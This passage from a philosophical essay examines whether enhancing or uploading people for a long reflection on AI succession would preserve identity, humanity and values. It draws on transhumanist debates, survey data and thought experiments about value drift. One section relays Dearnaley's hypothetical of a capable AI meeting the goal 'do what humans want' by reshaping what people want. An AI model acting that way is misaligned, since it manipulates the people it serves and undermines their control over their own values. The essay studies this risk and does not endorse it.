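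Transhumanists could instead accept that identity is a deep further fact. But then nobody knows which operations preserve it. Weir doubts that a superintelligent AI could find out, because the fact would not follow from anything it could observe about brains or behaviour. Either way, he says, people should prefer enhancements that change them as little as possible.

His argument works best against people who want to live forever. But someone who enhances herself to judge succession well might accept the operation even if she thought another person would wake up and finish the work. In a passage Weir quotes, Bostrom similarly suggests that we might be satisfied if parts of ourselves flourished, even if we no longer counted as the same person. Weir replies that leaving digital replicas of himself to posterity doesn't appeal to him, but a deliberator might care more about the verdict than about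 who delivers it.

### Turner and Schneider on merging with AI

Turner and Schneider imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells a package called Merge, which over five years augments a customer's mind and moves all of it to the cloud. They warn that Merge may kill the customer. If she is essentially her brain, it destroys her. If she is a soul, she has no way to know whether the soul will move to the cloud. If her survival depends on the continuity of her memories and traits, she may survive, unless the augmentation changes her memory or personality enough to break that continuity.

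Enthusiasts often say that the mind is a program, which can run on any suitable machine. Turner and Schneider object that a program is abstract, like an equation, and has no place or date, while a mind exists in time and has effects. Enthusiasts can answer that they meant a program running on a particular machine, which has a place and effects. But the same program running on two machines is two running programs, so this answer leads back to the problem of BioDave and DigiDave.

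Their own advice is "metaphysical humility". Philosophers have argued about identity for centuries, and an experiment is unlikely to settle the question because an upload would sincerely report having survived whether or not it had. They therefore want regulators to make sellers explain the controversy to customers, just as drug sellers would explain medical risks. They also provisionally prefer biological enhancements to ones that replace the brain.

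Caution can also carry risks. A dying woman who refuses Merge loses whatever chance of survival it offered, while a healthy woman who accepts it risks decades of life. Chalmers says he would happily upload gradually if the alternative were an increasingly slow biological life among faster minds. A long reflection should ease some of this pressure, since a deliberator who declines can leave the work to the next generation.

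### What philosophers and other people say

The 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, which 1,785 people completed, included an optional question on uploading. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* gives it as "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" Just over half of those who answered favoured death, and a little over a quarter favoured survival. Answers were more evenly divided on a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, with 40% for death and 35% for survival.

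Uploading did badly even though about 44% of respondents favoured a psychological view of identity and only 19% a biological one. Some may think survival requires the same brain, and others may doubt that an emulation would be conscious. The question also didn't say whether the replacement was gradual, which could change the answer. Respondents' views of identity clearly make some difference. In the 2009 survey, Chalmers reports, supporters of a psychological view favoured survival over death by 67% to 22% when asked about the teletransporter, while supporters of a biological view favoured death by 70% to 12%.

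People outside philosophy seem to care most about something neither account singles out. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) gave each of 148 Americans one of five versions of a story about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant after an accident. Participants rated whether the recipient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

| What Jim lost | Average answer |
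|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| Ability to recognise objects | 2.7 |
| Memories of his life | 3.7 |
| Desires | 3.7 |
| Moral conscience | 4.8 |

In a second study, 209 Americans imagined pills that each permanently removed one trait, and rated how much the person would change, from 0% to 100%. The average rating was 61% for moral traits, 52% for personality traits, and about 40% each for memories, desires and perception. The FORRT database lists a successful replication by Feldman and Wong in 2025.

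Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in 2018 that such studies confuse the two senses of "same". The objection is serious for the pill study, whose scale ran from "the same person as before" to "completely different now". People say that a friend is a different person since the divorce without thinking the old friend has died. The question about Jim was closer to numerical identity, but even the loss of his conscience moved the average answer only slightly past the neutral point of 4.

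Kevin Tobia's *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015) tested whether the direction of a moral change affects people's judgments about whether someone is still the same person. Gage was a railway worker whose character reportedly got worse after an iron rod went through his skull. Some participants read about a kind man who became cruel after such an accident, and others about a cruel man who became kind. Those who read about the man becoming cruel were more inclined to say he was no longer the same person.

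One possible reason is that people think everyone is good underneath. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) describe experiments in which adults took another person's "true self" to be morally good. On that assumption, a cruel man who becomes kind has become who he really was. But *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of a research project, reports that Jesse Prinz and Shaun Nichols found that moral change, for better or worse, disrupts perceived identity more than memory loss does.

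If these results carry over to enhancement, whether we say "the same person" may depend on whether we already approve of the change. Suppose a deliberator comes out of enhancement convinced that digital minds deserve the future more than humans do. Someone who agrees will say she has finally seen what she always cared about, while someone who is horrified will say the clinic has replaced her, even if the two agree on every fact about her brain and memories. Feelings about whether she is still herself are therefore poor evidence in an argument about succession, because they may only reflect the speaker's opinion of her conclusion.

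The same problem affects Chalmers's prediction that people will come to accept gradual uploading when they see friends and relatives go through it and behave normally. He is probably right about what people would say, but, as Corabi and Schneider point out, they would say the same about a replica they couldn't tell apart from the original.

### Does the succession argument need strict identity?

One half of the succession argument is that if the deciders are no longer the people who began the reflection, successors have already replaced humanity. Taken literally, this would make ordinary generational change a form of succession. Without great life extension, everyone who began a reflection lasting centuries would die before it ended. Their great-grandchildren would be numerically different people, but nobody would call that succession in the relevant sense.

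Strict identity is not enough to prevent succession either. Weir notes that if a person has something like a soul, she could in principle survive any change. She might survive as a being that had forgotten every human friend and no longer cared what happened to people. The same person would still be making the decision, but the things she had wanted to protect would no longer influence it.

The argument needs something closer to continuity of concern. The people who start the reflection want the deciders to understand what they cared about and take it seriously, even if the deciders reject some of it. Great-grandchildren can do this, and perhaps uploads can too. This continuity comes in degrees, so a series of enhancements could weaken it without succession happening on any particular day. Whether beings who kept it would also count as humanity is a different question.

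Strict identity still matters a great deal to the people undergoing the procedure. Great-grandparents die before the reflection ends, but the reflection doesn't kill them, whereas if the pessimists are right, putting all thousand islanders through scan-and-copy would kill every one of them, however faithfully the copies carry on their concerns. That would be very close to the painless replacement of everybody that Bostrom said we should strongly resist.

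## Would enhanced or uploaded people still be humanity?

Great-grandchildren who carry on their ancestors' concerns are plainly human today, but this would be less clear if a clinic had rewritten much of their DNA. People who write about humanity's future seldom say what they mean by "humanity". Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, quotes Ord as saying that the term should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. By that definition, an AI that humans created would be part of humanity if it was a moral agent. Humanity could then hand it the whole future without coming to an end, which seems to make humanity's survival too easy to achieve.

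### Four meanings of the word

"Humanity" can mean the biological species *Homo sapiens*. It can also mean the people now alive and everyone descended from them by birth, even if biologists would classify later generations as a different species. It can mean a community that shares a culture and hands it on. Or it can mean all beings with certain capacities or values, such as reason, consciousness and the ability to love.

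At present these meanings cover roughly the same beings, so nobody has had to choose between them. In the four cases below, a being could count as human under one meaning but not another. The first is great-grandchildren with so many genetic changes that they can't have children with unedited people. The second is uploads, which are emulations of people now living. The third is a woman who relies on an AI for more than 99% of her reasoning. The fourth is an AI system that learned from human books, films and conversations.

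| Meaning | Edited great-grandchildren | Uploads | Woman with her AI | AI trained on human culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | No | No | She is human, the AI isn't | No |
| Line of descent | Yes | Only if copying counts as descent | She belongs, the AI doesn't | Only if building counts as descent |
| Shared culture | Yes, if they still take part in it | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Capacities or values | Yes, if they keep the right ones | Yes, if they are conscious | Yes, though the AI may do most of the deciding | Only if it has them |

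Sauchelli tries widening the species meaning of "humanity" to include some of our descendants. Suppose damage to the environment makes our descendants evolve into a species biologists would rightly call new, but they still speak some of our languages and enjoy our books. Few people would call that the extinction of humanity. So humanity might be *Homo sapiens* plus any biological organisms properly related to it, by ancestry and perhaps by culture.

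This definition still leaves out uploads, which aren't biological organisms. A transhumanist who expects to survive uploading therefore can't accept it, because it implies that humanity would go extinct if everyone uploaded, even if they all survived. Sauchelli also imagines people who can stay alive in a ruined environment only by replacing everything except their brains with artificial parts, and who might later grow new bodies. A strictly biological account implies that these people died out when they replaced their bodies, which is hard to believe when they can still think and discuss growing new ones.

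In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2022) proposes a test that fits the cultural meaning. He asks whether a future civilisation could still appreciate Shakespeare, and whether anything in his plays would still be true of it. Hoel cares less about literature than about what the plays describe, such as parents and children, lovers and enemies. He thinks that if nothing in the plays matched how people lived, the future would no longer be human.

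Language models can already write competent essays about *King Lear*. Hoel answers that an AI may have no conscious experience, in which case it appreciates Shakespeare about as much as a wall painted with the words "I LOVE SHAKESPEARE". That is a fair answer, but it relies on consciousness, which is a capacity, so sharing a culture is not enough by itself.

The capacities meaning fits newborn babies poorly, since they have few of the capacities on anyone's list. It also implies that humanity would survive if a conscious, reasoning AI killed every person on Earth. Sauchelli accepts something close to this. If we are essentially minds, and minds don't need biology, some AI systems might count as some of us, and a world with only them need not be one in which we are extinct. It could still be a catastrophe, depending on how the others died. Sauchelli doubts that digital systems can have the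 right kind of consciousness, so this is not a prediction about present AI.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns combines several meanings of "humanity", defining it as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. One of her reasons for including bodies is that it may matter to us that those who flourish have human ones. Sauchelli asks why that should matter enough to guide anyone's choices.

### Going extinct by becoming something else

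In *Human Extinction* (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes several meanings of "human extinction". In terminal extinction the species disappears forever, and in final extinction it also leaves no successors. Phyletic extinction happens when a species disappears by evolving into another one. Normative extinction happens when humanity has successors, but they lack something so valuable, such as consciousness, that we might as well have died out. Extinction is premature if it happens before humanity achieves some important aim. Finishing the long reflection might be such an aim.

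Enhancement could cause phyletic extinction without normative extinction, or the reverse. If every baby had a genetic edit whose only effect was to stop them having children with anyone who lacked it, a new species might eventually replace *Homo sapiens*, but people would go on falling in love and arguing about politics as before. If an edit instead removed all affection for other people but left fertility alone, biologists would still classify the carriers as *Homo sapiens*, though most of what we value about human life would be gone.

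In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, Rueda explains how people could create a new species. Biologists usually group organisms into a species by shared ancestry, similar genomes and the ability to interbreed. Gene-editing tools can delete, replace or insert genes, and changes to embryos can pass to later generations. Scientists might also add genes from other animals. Over a very long time, accumulated edits could make edited people's genomes so different that they could no longer have viable children with unedited people.

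Rueda thinks the old and new species would probably live at the same time, since many people would refuse to take part. In that case the old species would not have gone extinct, but posthumans could still succeed it, for example by making every important decision while ordinary people lived quietly beside them.

Rueda also asks whether humanity might have a duty to let posthumans replace it. He formulates a principle that enhancement should aim to create posthuman lives substantially more valuable than ours. A strict utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible and doesn't care which species has it, could conclude that humanity ought to bring about its own extinction. If posthumans had twice the well-being of humans on average, six billion of them would have more total well-being than ten billion of us.

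He rejects the principle for several reasons. A partial replacement could divide society badly. Present people and animals would also lose a great deal for the sake of beings who might never exist. And we don't know what posthumans would value, any more than a chimpanzee could guess what humans enjoy, so we might work for centuries towards lives that posthumans found worthless.

These are strong reasons against trying to create a new species, but Rueda admits they don't cover creating one unintentionally. Parents might choose moderate enhancements only to make their children healthier and cleverer, and the changes could still add up to a new species. The parents could say they foresaw this side effect but didn't intend it. Rueda doubts that anyone who takes the far future seriously can be satisfied with that defence, because the side effect is the end of the human species.

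### Agar's objection and weak transhumanism

The philosopher Nicholas Agar supports moderate enhancement and opposes radical enhancement. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, describes his reasons.

Agar thinks an enhanced person would find her earlier life boring and irrelevant and would forget much of it because it no longer seemed important, so her old self would effectively be dead.

Agar also worries that posthumans might have a higher moral status than unenhanced people, which might justify treating unenhanced people much as people now treat animals, for example by using them in medical experiments. Even kind posthumans would spoil some valuable things. Unenhanced scientists would have to accept theories they could never understand. Sport would suffer too, because spectators enjoy feats they can partly imagine performing, and a jogger who can imagine running a fast marathon can't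 really imagine running at 100 miles an hour.

A transhumanist can answer that posthumans would enjoy better sports and better science. Agar responds that people should judge the choice by what they value now, not by what they would value after making it.

Brennan accepts most of this, but he points out that Agar imagines unenhanced adults making the whole change at once. Brennan proposes that one generation adopt moderate enhancements and live with them until they are normal. The next generation could then add a little more. He calls this weak transhumanism, because it shares the transhumanists' goal but pursues it more slowly.

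If each generation exceeded its parents in some ability by only 10%, the ability would be nearly eleven times its original level after 25 generations, or a little over six centuries. That much change could happen during a long reflection lasting centuries.

A baby born in the twenty-fifth generation would still need all 25 sets of changes, which would be a radical enhancement for that baby. Brennan therefore says that many of the changes must come before birth or in early childhood. A child under two has only a rudimentary identity and will forget those years, so Agar's worry about losing one's past hardly applies. After that age, nobody should change more than moderately from their own starting point. If the only available next step were radical, people should stop.

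Brennan makes one exception. Some groups might refuse enhancement for generations, as the Amish refuse much modern technology, and a member might later want to catch up with everyone else. He would allow this after a careful assessment, like the one for voluntary euthanasia, and says such a person could rightly choose to "psychologically euthanise" themselves. So he agrees with Agar about how dangerous such a large change is for an adult.

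Brennan also concedes that humanity as a whole would lose something. Our remote descendants might feel about us as we feel about *Homo erectus*, an extinct relative whose last known members lived about 108,000 years ago. Brennan considers whether being much closer to us in time would make them care more. He thinks that if *Homo erectus* had still been around 500 years ago, we would be more curious about its biology but would still look to *Homo sapiens* for our history and philosophy. He defends the loss on the grounds that people would have chosen it while trying to improve themselves, and could have stopped at every stage.

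### What small steps can and can't preserve

The hope that small steps will keep everyone human has the same structure as the ancient paradox of the heap:

1. People now alive are humanity.
2. If one generation is humanity, so is the next, because it is only slightly different.
3. So the twenty-fifth generation is humanity, however different it is from us.

The same reasoning would show that a single grain of sand is a heap. A million grains make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, so removing all but one, a grain at a time, should still leave a heap. That conclusion is false, even though nobody can say which grain made the difference. Similarly, no *Homo erectus* mother gave birth to a child of a different species, but *Homo erectus* no longer exists.

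Whether the reasoning works for humanity depends on what "humanity" means. Descent survives any number of steps, because a descendant of my descendant is my descendant. But resemblance can be lost along the way, since each generation might understand its parents' jokes and griefs very well while the twenty-fifth understood nothing of ours. The ability to interbreed can also be lost this way. In California, populations of *Ensatina* salamanders form a ring around the Central Valley. Neighbouring populations interbreed, but where the two ends meet, the salamanders mostly don't.

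So small steps guarantee that our successors will be humanity in the sense of descent, and in no other sense. (Chalmers's argument about Dave's brain had a similar structure, but it was about numerical identity, which also survives any number of steps.)

Brennan discusses the heap for a different reason. A critic might say that if nobody can tell where moderate enhancement ends, "radical" means nothing. He answers that some cases are clearly radical, such as telepathy or a lifespan of 1,000 years, just as some piles are clearly heaps. He also lists four signs of a radical enhancement:

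- It gives someone an ability that no unenhanced human could have.
- It starts a serious debate about whether the person's moral status has changed.
- It greatly changes what can harm the person.
- It leaves enhanced and unenhanced people unable to relate to each other.

But Brennan concedes that we and his twenty-fifth generation might also be unable to relate to each other. His method largely answers Agar's worry about the individual, because nobody has to live through a break with their own past. It answers the worry about baffled scientists only if everyone takes part. It doesn't answer the worry that humanity will lose touch with what it was, because the loss is just as large, though spread over so many generations that none of them notices it.

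Brennan's main safeguard is that people vote before each new set of enhancements, which gives them real chances to stop that a single leap would not. But the twelfth generation would be voting on whether to become slightly different from the eleventh, and would probably see a small benefit and a small loss. No generation would vote on whether to turn people like us into people like the twenty-fifth. The votes would protect against the accumulated loss only if voters compared themselves with the people who started the process, who would be long dead.

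### Does it matter how fast, or from whom?

Some people accept enhanced descendants but reject AI successors, while others see no difference in principle between the two. *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a news report that Google co-founder Larry Page, at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, accused Musk of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to future digital life. Musk agreed that he was pro-human. The view that AI should replace humanity, or that it would be fine if it did, is now called successionism.

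In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery argues against replacing humanity with successors because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She wouldn't have her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. She doesn't claim that biological humans have more objective value than other minds.

This gives Finneron-Burns a possible answer to Sauchelli, since few people think they need a theory to justify loving their children. Panickssery's defence, that her preference is hardwired, is weaker. A commenter replied that he has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him and works hard to suppress it. But most people who think about it want to lose that kind of urge and keep their love for their families.

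Panickssery accepts extremely gradual improvement, as long as each generation comes from the one before and has its approval. She compares this to chimpanzees evolving into humans (strictly, the two share an ancestor). She contrasts it with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Even if the llamas are better than the chimpanzees in every way, the chimpanzees had no reason to want this future.

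The change in the llama story could be as slow as human evolution, so speed can't be the main difference. Panickssery's other examples support this, because both involve changes that could be very quick. She says it might be fine to upload her family and run their lives and evolution at enormous speed, if the uploads really were her family and every generation had a full life. She is unsure about editing herself gene by gene into her own remote descendant, but leans towards accepting it if she could reflect on each step and endorse it.

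A gradual change could still replace humanity, however. Suppose people come to prefer AI companions and heirs, and each couple has only one child. Each generation would be half the size of the last, so ten billion people would dwindle to about one after 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Nobody would have been killed, and AI would not have taken over on any particular date, but people would still have been replaced, as in the llama story but without the sterilisation.

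Hoel often agrees with Panickssery, but he draws the line somewhere else. He rejects AI successors, the merging of human brains into one mind, and a genetically designed elite, even though its members would be our descendants. He is content for people to live for hundreds of years, or even to eliminate disease and death. He cares whether we could recognise the result, so a change that fails his Shakespeare test fails it whether it takes a decade or a million years.

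Hoel admits that a recognisably human future, one Shakespeare could have written about, would still contain racism and religious wars, and perhaps another holocaust. One commenter on his essay thought humanness was the first thing to get rid of, because people's habit of putting small present comforts ahead of enormous future harms is destroying the planet. But someone could edit out that habit and leave *Romeo and Juliet* intelligible, so Hoel's test of recognisability permits more improvement than the commenter assumed.

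The economist Robin Hanson doubts that biological and artificial descendants differ in principle. He argues that, over a long enough time, our biological descendants would also become very unlike us and would probably hold values we would dislike. AI systems are also our descendants in a sense, because people make them and they learn from human culture. Hanson therefore thinks that much of the fear of AI is really a fear of the future. The roboticist Hans Moravec similarly called such machines our "mind children".

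Adoption gives this idea some support. Adopted children share no genes with their parents, but their parents don't think of them as lesser heirs, so passing on a way of life can create a real family tie. However, adoptive parents choose to adopt, and their choice doesn't stop their neighbours from having children. Kulveit (2025) objects in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that most people want their own children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about AI succession are force and trickery.

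Hanson's argument is stronger against someone like Brennan. If it is acceptable for the twenty-fifth generation to have nothing in common with us, it is hard to explain why an AI with just as little in common with us would be so much worse, provided that nobody was harmed or deceived. The only remaining difference is ancestry. Some people, such as Panickssery, care about ancestry for its own sake. Others feel no closer to humans ten thousand years from now than to an AI civilisation. It is hard to see what argument could show that either group is mistaken.

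Kulveit believes that successionist ideologies are false and dangerous, but he doesn't rule out succession permanently. He says people often defend the claim that the kind of succession we are likely to get is good by arguing for a different claim, that some kind of succession might one day be desirable. He thinks a future humanity might choose, after reflection, to hand over to successors. But individual humans could become much smarter and wiser than they are now, and he would leave the decision to them.

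So even a firm opponent of AI successionism may take for granted that much smarter humans would still be "us", a claim that contradicts the succession argument.

### When enhancement would be succession

If humanity is a species, uploading everyone would be succession immediately, and genetic enhancement would become succession once enhanced people could no longer interbreed with the rest. But an edit that only prevented interbreeding would also be succession, even though it would change nothing that anyone wanted to protect. This definition makes it easy to argue that enhancement or uploading is succession, but the conclusion is not very interesting.

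Defining humanity as a line of descent is too lenient, because no amount of genetic enhancement would then count as succession. Our descendants might keep unenhanced people as livestock, and their being related to us would hardly make that better. Ancestry is a reason to care what happens to our descendants, but it doesn't mean they are carrying on anything we value.

The meanings of "humanity" based on culture and capacities fit the worry better. Moderate enhancement needn't damage either the culture or the capacities. A historian with a better memory still knows what it is to lose a friend, so if people like her decided whether humanity should have successors, humanity would be deciding. An upload could also count as part of humanity, whatever it was made of, but only if it was conscious, and a moving description of a friend's death wouldn't be enough.

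Radical enhancement could fail in either respect, even if it took six centuries. But the third premise of the succession argument is that making people good enough reasoners *does* change them so much that they are no longer human. In the sense that matters here, this is true only if becoming a much better reasoner makes someone lose her understanding of ordinary human life or her concern for it, and being eleven times better at logic doesn't obviously do that.

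## Can a mind be made cleverer without changing what it values?

An enhancement that makes someone better at logic might also make her care less about ordinary people, even if better logic alone would not. In a chess program, one part of the code searches through possible moves and another scores the positions, so an engineer can easily deepen the search without changing the scoring. Nobody has found a separate part of the human brain that stores values. Dopamine, for example, affects attention and learning but also how much people want things. A drug that improved a deliberator's concentration by raising her dopamine could therefore also change what she considers worth her attention.

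One person reported that an antidepressant greatly improved their energy and mood but also drew them into pointless arguments. They doubted they would have noticed the extra stubbornness if they had been less introspective. One anecdote is weak evidence about the drug, but it illustrates how value drift might begin. Value drift is gradual change in what a person or society cares about, whether chosen or not.

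### Yudkowsky on brains and their parts

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that we should expect side effects like this. Evolution shaped each part of the brain to work with the other parts as they were. If surgeons enlarge one part, all the others end up working in conditions they never adapted to.

Children with Williams syndrome, which results from a missing piece of chromosome 7, are extremely sociable and lack the usual fear of unfamiliar adults. They often talk early and fluently but may never learn simple arithmetic. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon explains some of this by the brain's proportions. The back of the cortex is smaller than usual while the front is about normal, so signals from the front, including some social emotions, have more influence than they normally would. If Deacon is right, changing the proportions of a brain can change whom a person trusts and how much they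 want company.

Some readers doubted the example. One suggested that the children talk well because they get so much practice, and another that linguists find errors in their speech that casual listeners miss. But neither point explains why the children don't fear strangers, which is the part of the example that concerns values.

Yudkowsky thinks the danger grows with each upgrade. A brain may tolerate one change, but the fifth is made to a brain that four others have already pushed outside its normal range. Some forms of madness might take a while to appear. A person's goals might also shift with her emotional balance, too slowly for her to notice. He still favours enhancement, and thinks a very capable AI might manage it by adjusting everything that depends on each part it changed.

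His evidence is better for breakdown than for drift. He says a slight chemical imbalance can cause psychosis, but he has no case of an enhancement that changed someone's goals without their noticing. Such a case would be hard to find even if it existed. Safety testing could also make drift more likely to go undetected. Researchers would reject upgrades that left people confused or psychotic and keep the ones after which people reasoned well and felt fine, and some of those might have changed what people cared about.

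### Why hasn't evolution done it already?

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, offer a way to tell promising enhancements from risky ones. They ask of any proposed improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If nobody has a good answer, the improvement probably has a hidden cost. They describe three kinds of good answer:

- **Conditions have changed.** The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in a newborn. A hungrier brain was dangerous when food was scarce. The birth canal also limited the size of babies' heads, and caesarean sections have partly removed that limit.
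- **People want things that evolution didn't select for.** Contraception is an improvement for people who want to plan their families, though natural selection would hardly favour it.
- **People have new tools.** Some improvements need materials or techniques that natural selection had no way to produce.

Slightly prolonging brain growth in infancy looks promising on this test, because the main drawbacks used to be the extra food needed and difficult births. Bostrom and Sandberg are more cautious about drugs such as modafinil that let people sleep less, because sleep does more than save energy and scientists don't fully understand its other functions.

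This is a good reply to anyone who thinks evolution has already found every safe improvement. But the test is for a net benefit, and an enhancement can have one while changing someone's values. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined a genetic variant that makes someone a genius who wants only one child. Evolution would have eliminated the variant because its carriers had too few descendants, so it passes the test even though it would have changed what they wanted from life.

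Improving concentration could involve a similar trade-off. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that our ancestors needed to notice predators at the edge of their attention, and that modern people might do better with less of this awareness and more focus. But a deliberator might use the same awareness to notice that someone was upset.

Other readers thought Yudkowsky made the brain sound too delicate. Biological systems often keep working when the amounts of their chemicals vary, and people sometimes relearn skills after severe brain damage because the brain rewires itself. These readers thought the brain might also adapt to moderate enhancements if they came slowly. Yudkowsky answers that evolution makes brains robust against problems they have regularly faced, such as losing single neurons, but not necessarily against new ones. A brain that successfully rewired itself around an implant would keep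 its abilities, but its values might still change.

Another suggestion was to speed up every part of the brain by the same proportion, to avoid upsetting the balance between the parts. This would be easiest with an upload. But for an upload running at five times normal speed, a ten-minute conversation with an ordinary friend would feel like fifty minutes. She might drift away from her old friends simply because they seemed so slow.

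### When "what humans want" stops being a fixed target

Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer, describes what he calls the mutable values problem. Suppose people build a very capable AI and tell it to find out what humans want and do it. What people want depends partly on their upbringing and culture, which the AI will inevitably affect. It could follow the instruction by giving people what they already want, or by getting them to want something easier to supply. Its own goal would stay the same either way, just as someone who aims to wear the latest fashions can keep that aim while replacing all her clothes.

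Upbringing can change people only so much, but Dearnaley thinks genetic engineering and brain implants would remove most of the limits. He supposes that psychopathy is mainly genetic and affects 2 to 4% of people. Most other people would like to be rid of it, and gene editing might remove it humanely within a couple of generations. But what humans wanted before the change included the psychopaths' wishes. Hardly anyone would object afterwards, because the change would have left no psychopaths to object.

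Few people would miss psychopathy. But the same method could create approval for almost anything, including replacing humanity.

Telling the AI to follow unmodified human values is an obvious remedy, but it requires choosing a period to take those values from, and Dearnaley can't find a good one. Hunter-gatherers lived as humans evolved to live, but they had no views on uploading. People living just before advanced AI may have views on it, but naive ones, because they have never lived with the technology. Averaging values over a long period only slows the change, and small changes can still add up to an enormous one if nothing counteracts them.

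Dearnaley tentatively proposes counting only values that could belong to people whose genes would equip them to survive with Stone Age technology, which would exclude values that came from an implant. This provides a fixed standard, but it is strange to let fitness for hunting and gathering decide whose opinion of uploads matters. Dearnaley also notes that the AI would have to keep considering what psychopaths would have wanted, even after there were none left. He is unsure whether to bind the future to what present humans could roughly approve of or accept that our descendants will eventually move beyond that.

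A long reflection would face this problem even without AI. The instruction to do whatever humanity wants after reflecting has no definite meaning until people decide which changes to their values to allow during the reflection.

### A hundred small upgrades

Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) imagines that someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He could give the money to charity and would hardly be more dangerous, so he accepts. Suppose he is always willing to become up to 5% more murderous than he currently is. The original Gandhi plans to stop after five pills, but once he has taken them, his values have changed slightly and he is willing to take five more.

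Upgrades could have the same effect even if nobody meant them to alter values. Suppose each upgrade preserves 99% of the remaining agreement with the first mind, and each mind agrees with the next on 99% of their values. Suppose too that a mind endorses any successor that agrees with it on at least 95%. After *n* upgrades, agreement with the first mind is 0.99ⁿ.

| Upgrades | Agreement with the first mind | Endorsed by the first mind? | Endorsed by the mind just before? |
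|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 95.1% | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 94.1% | No | Yes |
| 50 | 60.5% | No | Yes |
| 100 | 36.6% | No | Yes |

If asked, each mind would sincerely approve its next upgrade, through all hundred upgrades. Yet the first mind would endorse only the first five successors, and the last successor would share about 37% of the first mind's values.

A step can also make the next one look less extreme. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects, Plus …* gives an example from gun control. If a country has no handgun ban, banning all handguns looks extreme. Once it bans small, cheap handguns, banning all handguns may become the middle option between the existing law and a ban on all firearms. Merging with an AI might similarly look moderate to people who already had memory implants.

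The 37% depends on some strong assumptions. It treats agreement as a single number, such as the share of moral questions two minds answer alike, so a change of mind about table manners counts as much as one about whether humans matter. It also assumes that lost agreement never returns. If instead every question had a yes-or-no answer and each upgrade reversed a random 1% of them, some answers would change back, and about 57% would match the first mind's after a hundred upgrades. Two people who answered by tossing coins would match on about half. The first mind would still endorse only the first five successors.

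Correction would help a great deal if engineers compared every mind with the first one, perhaps using a saved copy. If they removed a fifth of the total disagreement after each upgrade, agreement would settle at about 96%, and the first mind would endorse every successor. Correction would help much less if they compared each mind only with the one before. Even if they undid half of each new loss, the last mind's agreement with the first would be only 61%. But strong correction also preserves the first mind's mistakes. If the first mind had been Aristotle's, the engineers would have kept pulling its successors back towards his defence of slavery.

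The direction of drift matters too. Suppose deliberators oppose handing the future to AI by 60% to 40%. The result stays the same if equal numbers change sides in each direction, but if each upgrade converts 1% of the remaining opponents and nobody else, the opponents lose their majority at the nineteenth upgrade. That would be progress if the upgrades were correcting a mistake, but each mind would approve of the next whether the drift led towards the truth or away from it.

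A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* points out that short trials for value drift are best at catching changes that go obviously wrong after a step or two. Slow drift might become visible only in a much longer trial.

### Growth or damage?

People's values also change without technology. One reader told Yudkowsky that this happens all the time and that we tend to be happy about it, because our goals have improved by our new standards. But being content afterwards is poor evidence that a change was good, because people would say the same about almost any change. Another reader replied that someone who deleted their own intelligence wouldn't regret it either.

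*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, argues that some value changes are legitimate and others are not, and warns against preventing legitimate changes as well as causing illegitimate ones. In a longer version of the argument, a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it herself. This draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's work on aspiration, in which people try to acquire values they don't yet have. For example, someone bored by classical music might take a music course because she hopes to love it. A deliberator who chose enhancement in the hope of becoming wiser could be doing something similar. But if she chose a memory implant and it also dulled her sympathy for children, choosing the implant would not be enough to show that she directed that change.

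Better reasoning can change someone's moral opinions without changing the values underneath. A man who has always opposed causing needless pain might approve of fishing because he thinks fish can't feel pain, and then change his mind when he learns that they can. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how AI use can disempower people, treats this kind of correction as appropriate. It also allows a person to adopt a new view from an AI if she has thought it through and feels that it authentically represents her values. That feeling is a less useful test for enhancement, because an upgrade that altered her values might also alter which values felt authentic.

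A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *Mahatma Armstrong CEVed to death* discusses a test that doesn't rely on the changed person's feelings. The later self tries to persuade the earlier one by text, using only if-then statements with probabilities. If the earlier self is persuaded, that is some evidence that the change could have come from reasons he already accepted. The commenter wasn't sure that such messages would rule out brainwashing or convince many racists that racism is wrong. A racist might have to live among the people he despised before he understood his mistake, so even a real improvement could fail the test.

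Ordinary ageing would often fail this test too. A hot-tempered man may calm down partly because his hormones change, without anyone having persuaded him of anything. People accept such changes partly because they are slow. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) says that a person's underlying ranking of values usually changes only over years. A review it cites found that 25 experiments had produced small-to-medium shifts in the priorities people reported, but shifts reported straight after an experiment may not last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports longer-lasting effects, which suggests that values may sometimes change faster.

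Ageing also affects people at different times, so a society always has young and old people who can disagree with each other. If ten thousand deliberators received the same implant in the same year, their values might all shift together, so none of them would seem odd to the rest.

*Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) explains that psychologists study both changes in a group's average and whether people keep their rank order within the group. Rank order is a standard measure, but it would miss a change that everyone shared. If everyone became 20% less concerned about strangers, their rank order would stay the same. Researchers would also need to check the average, preferably against that of people without the implant.

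### Would unenhanced people have agreed?

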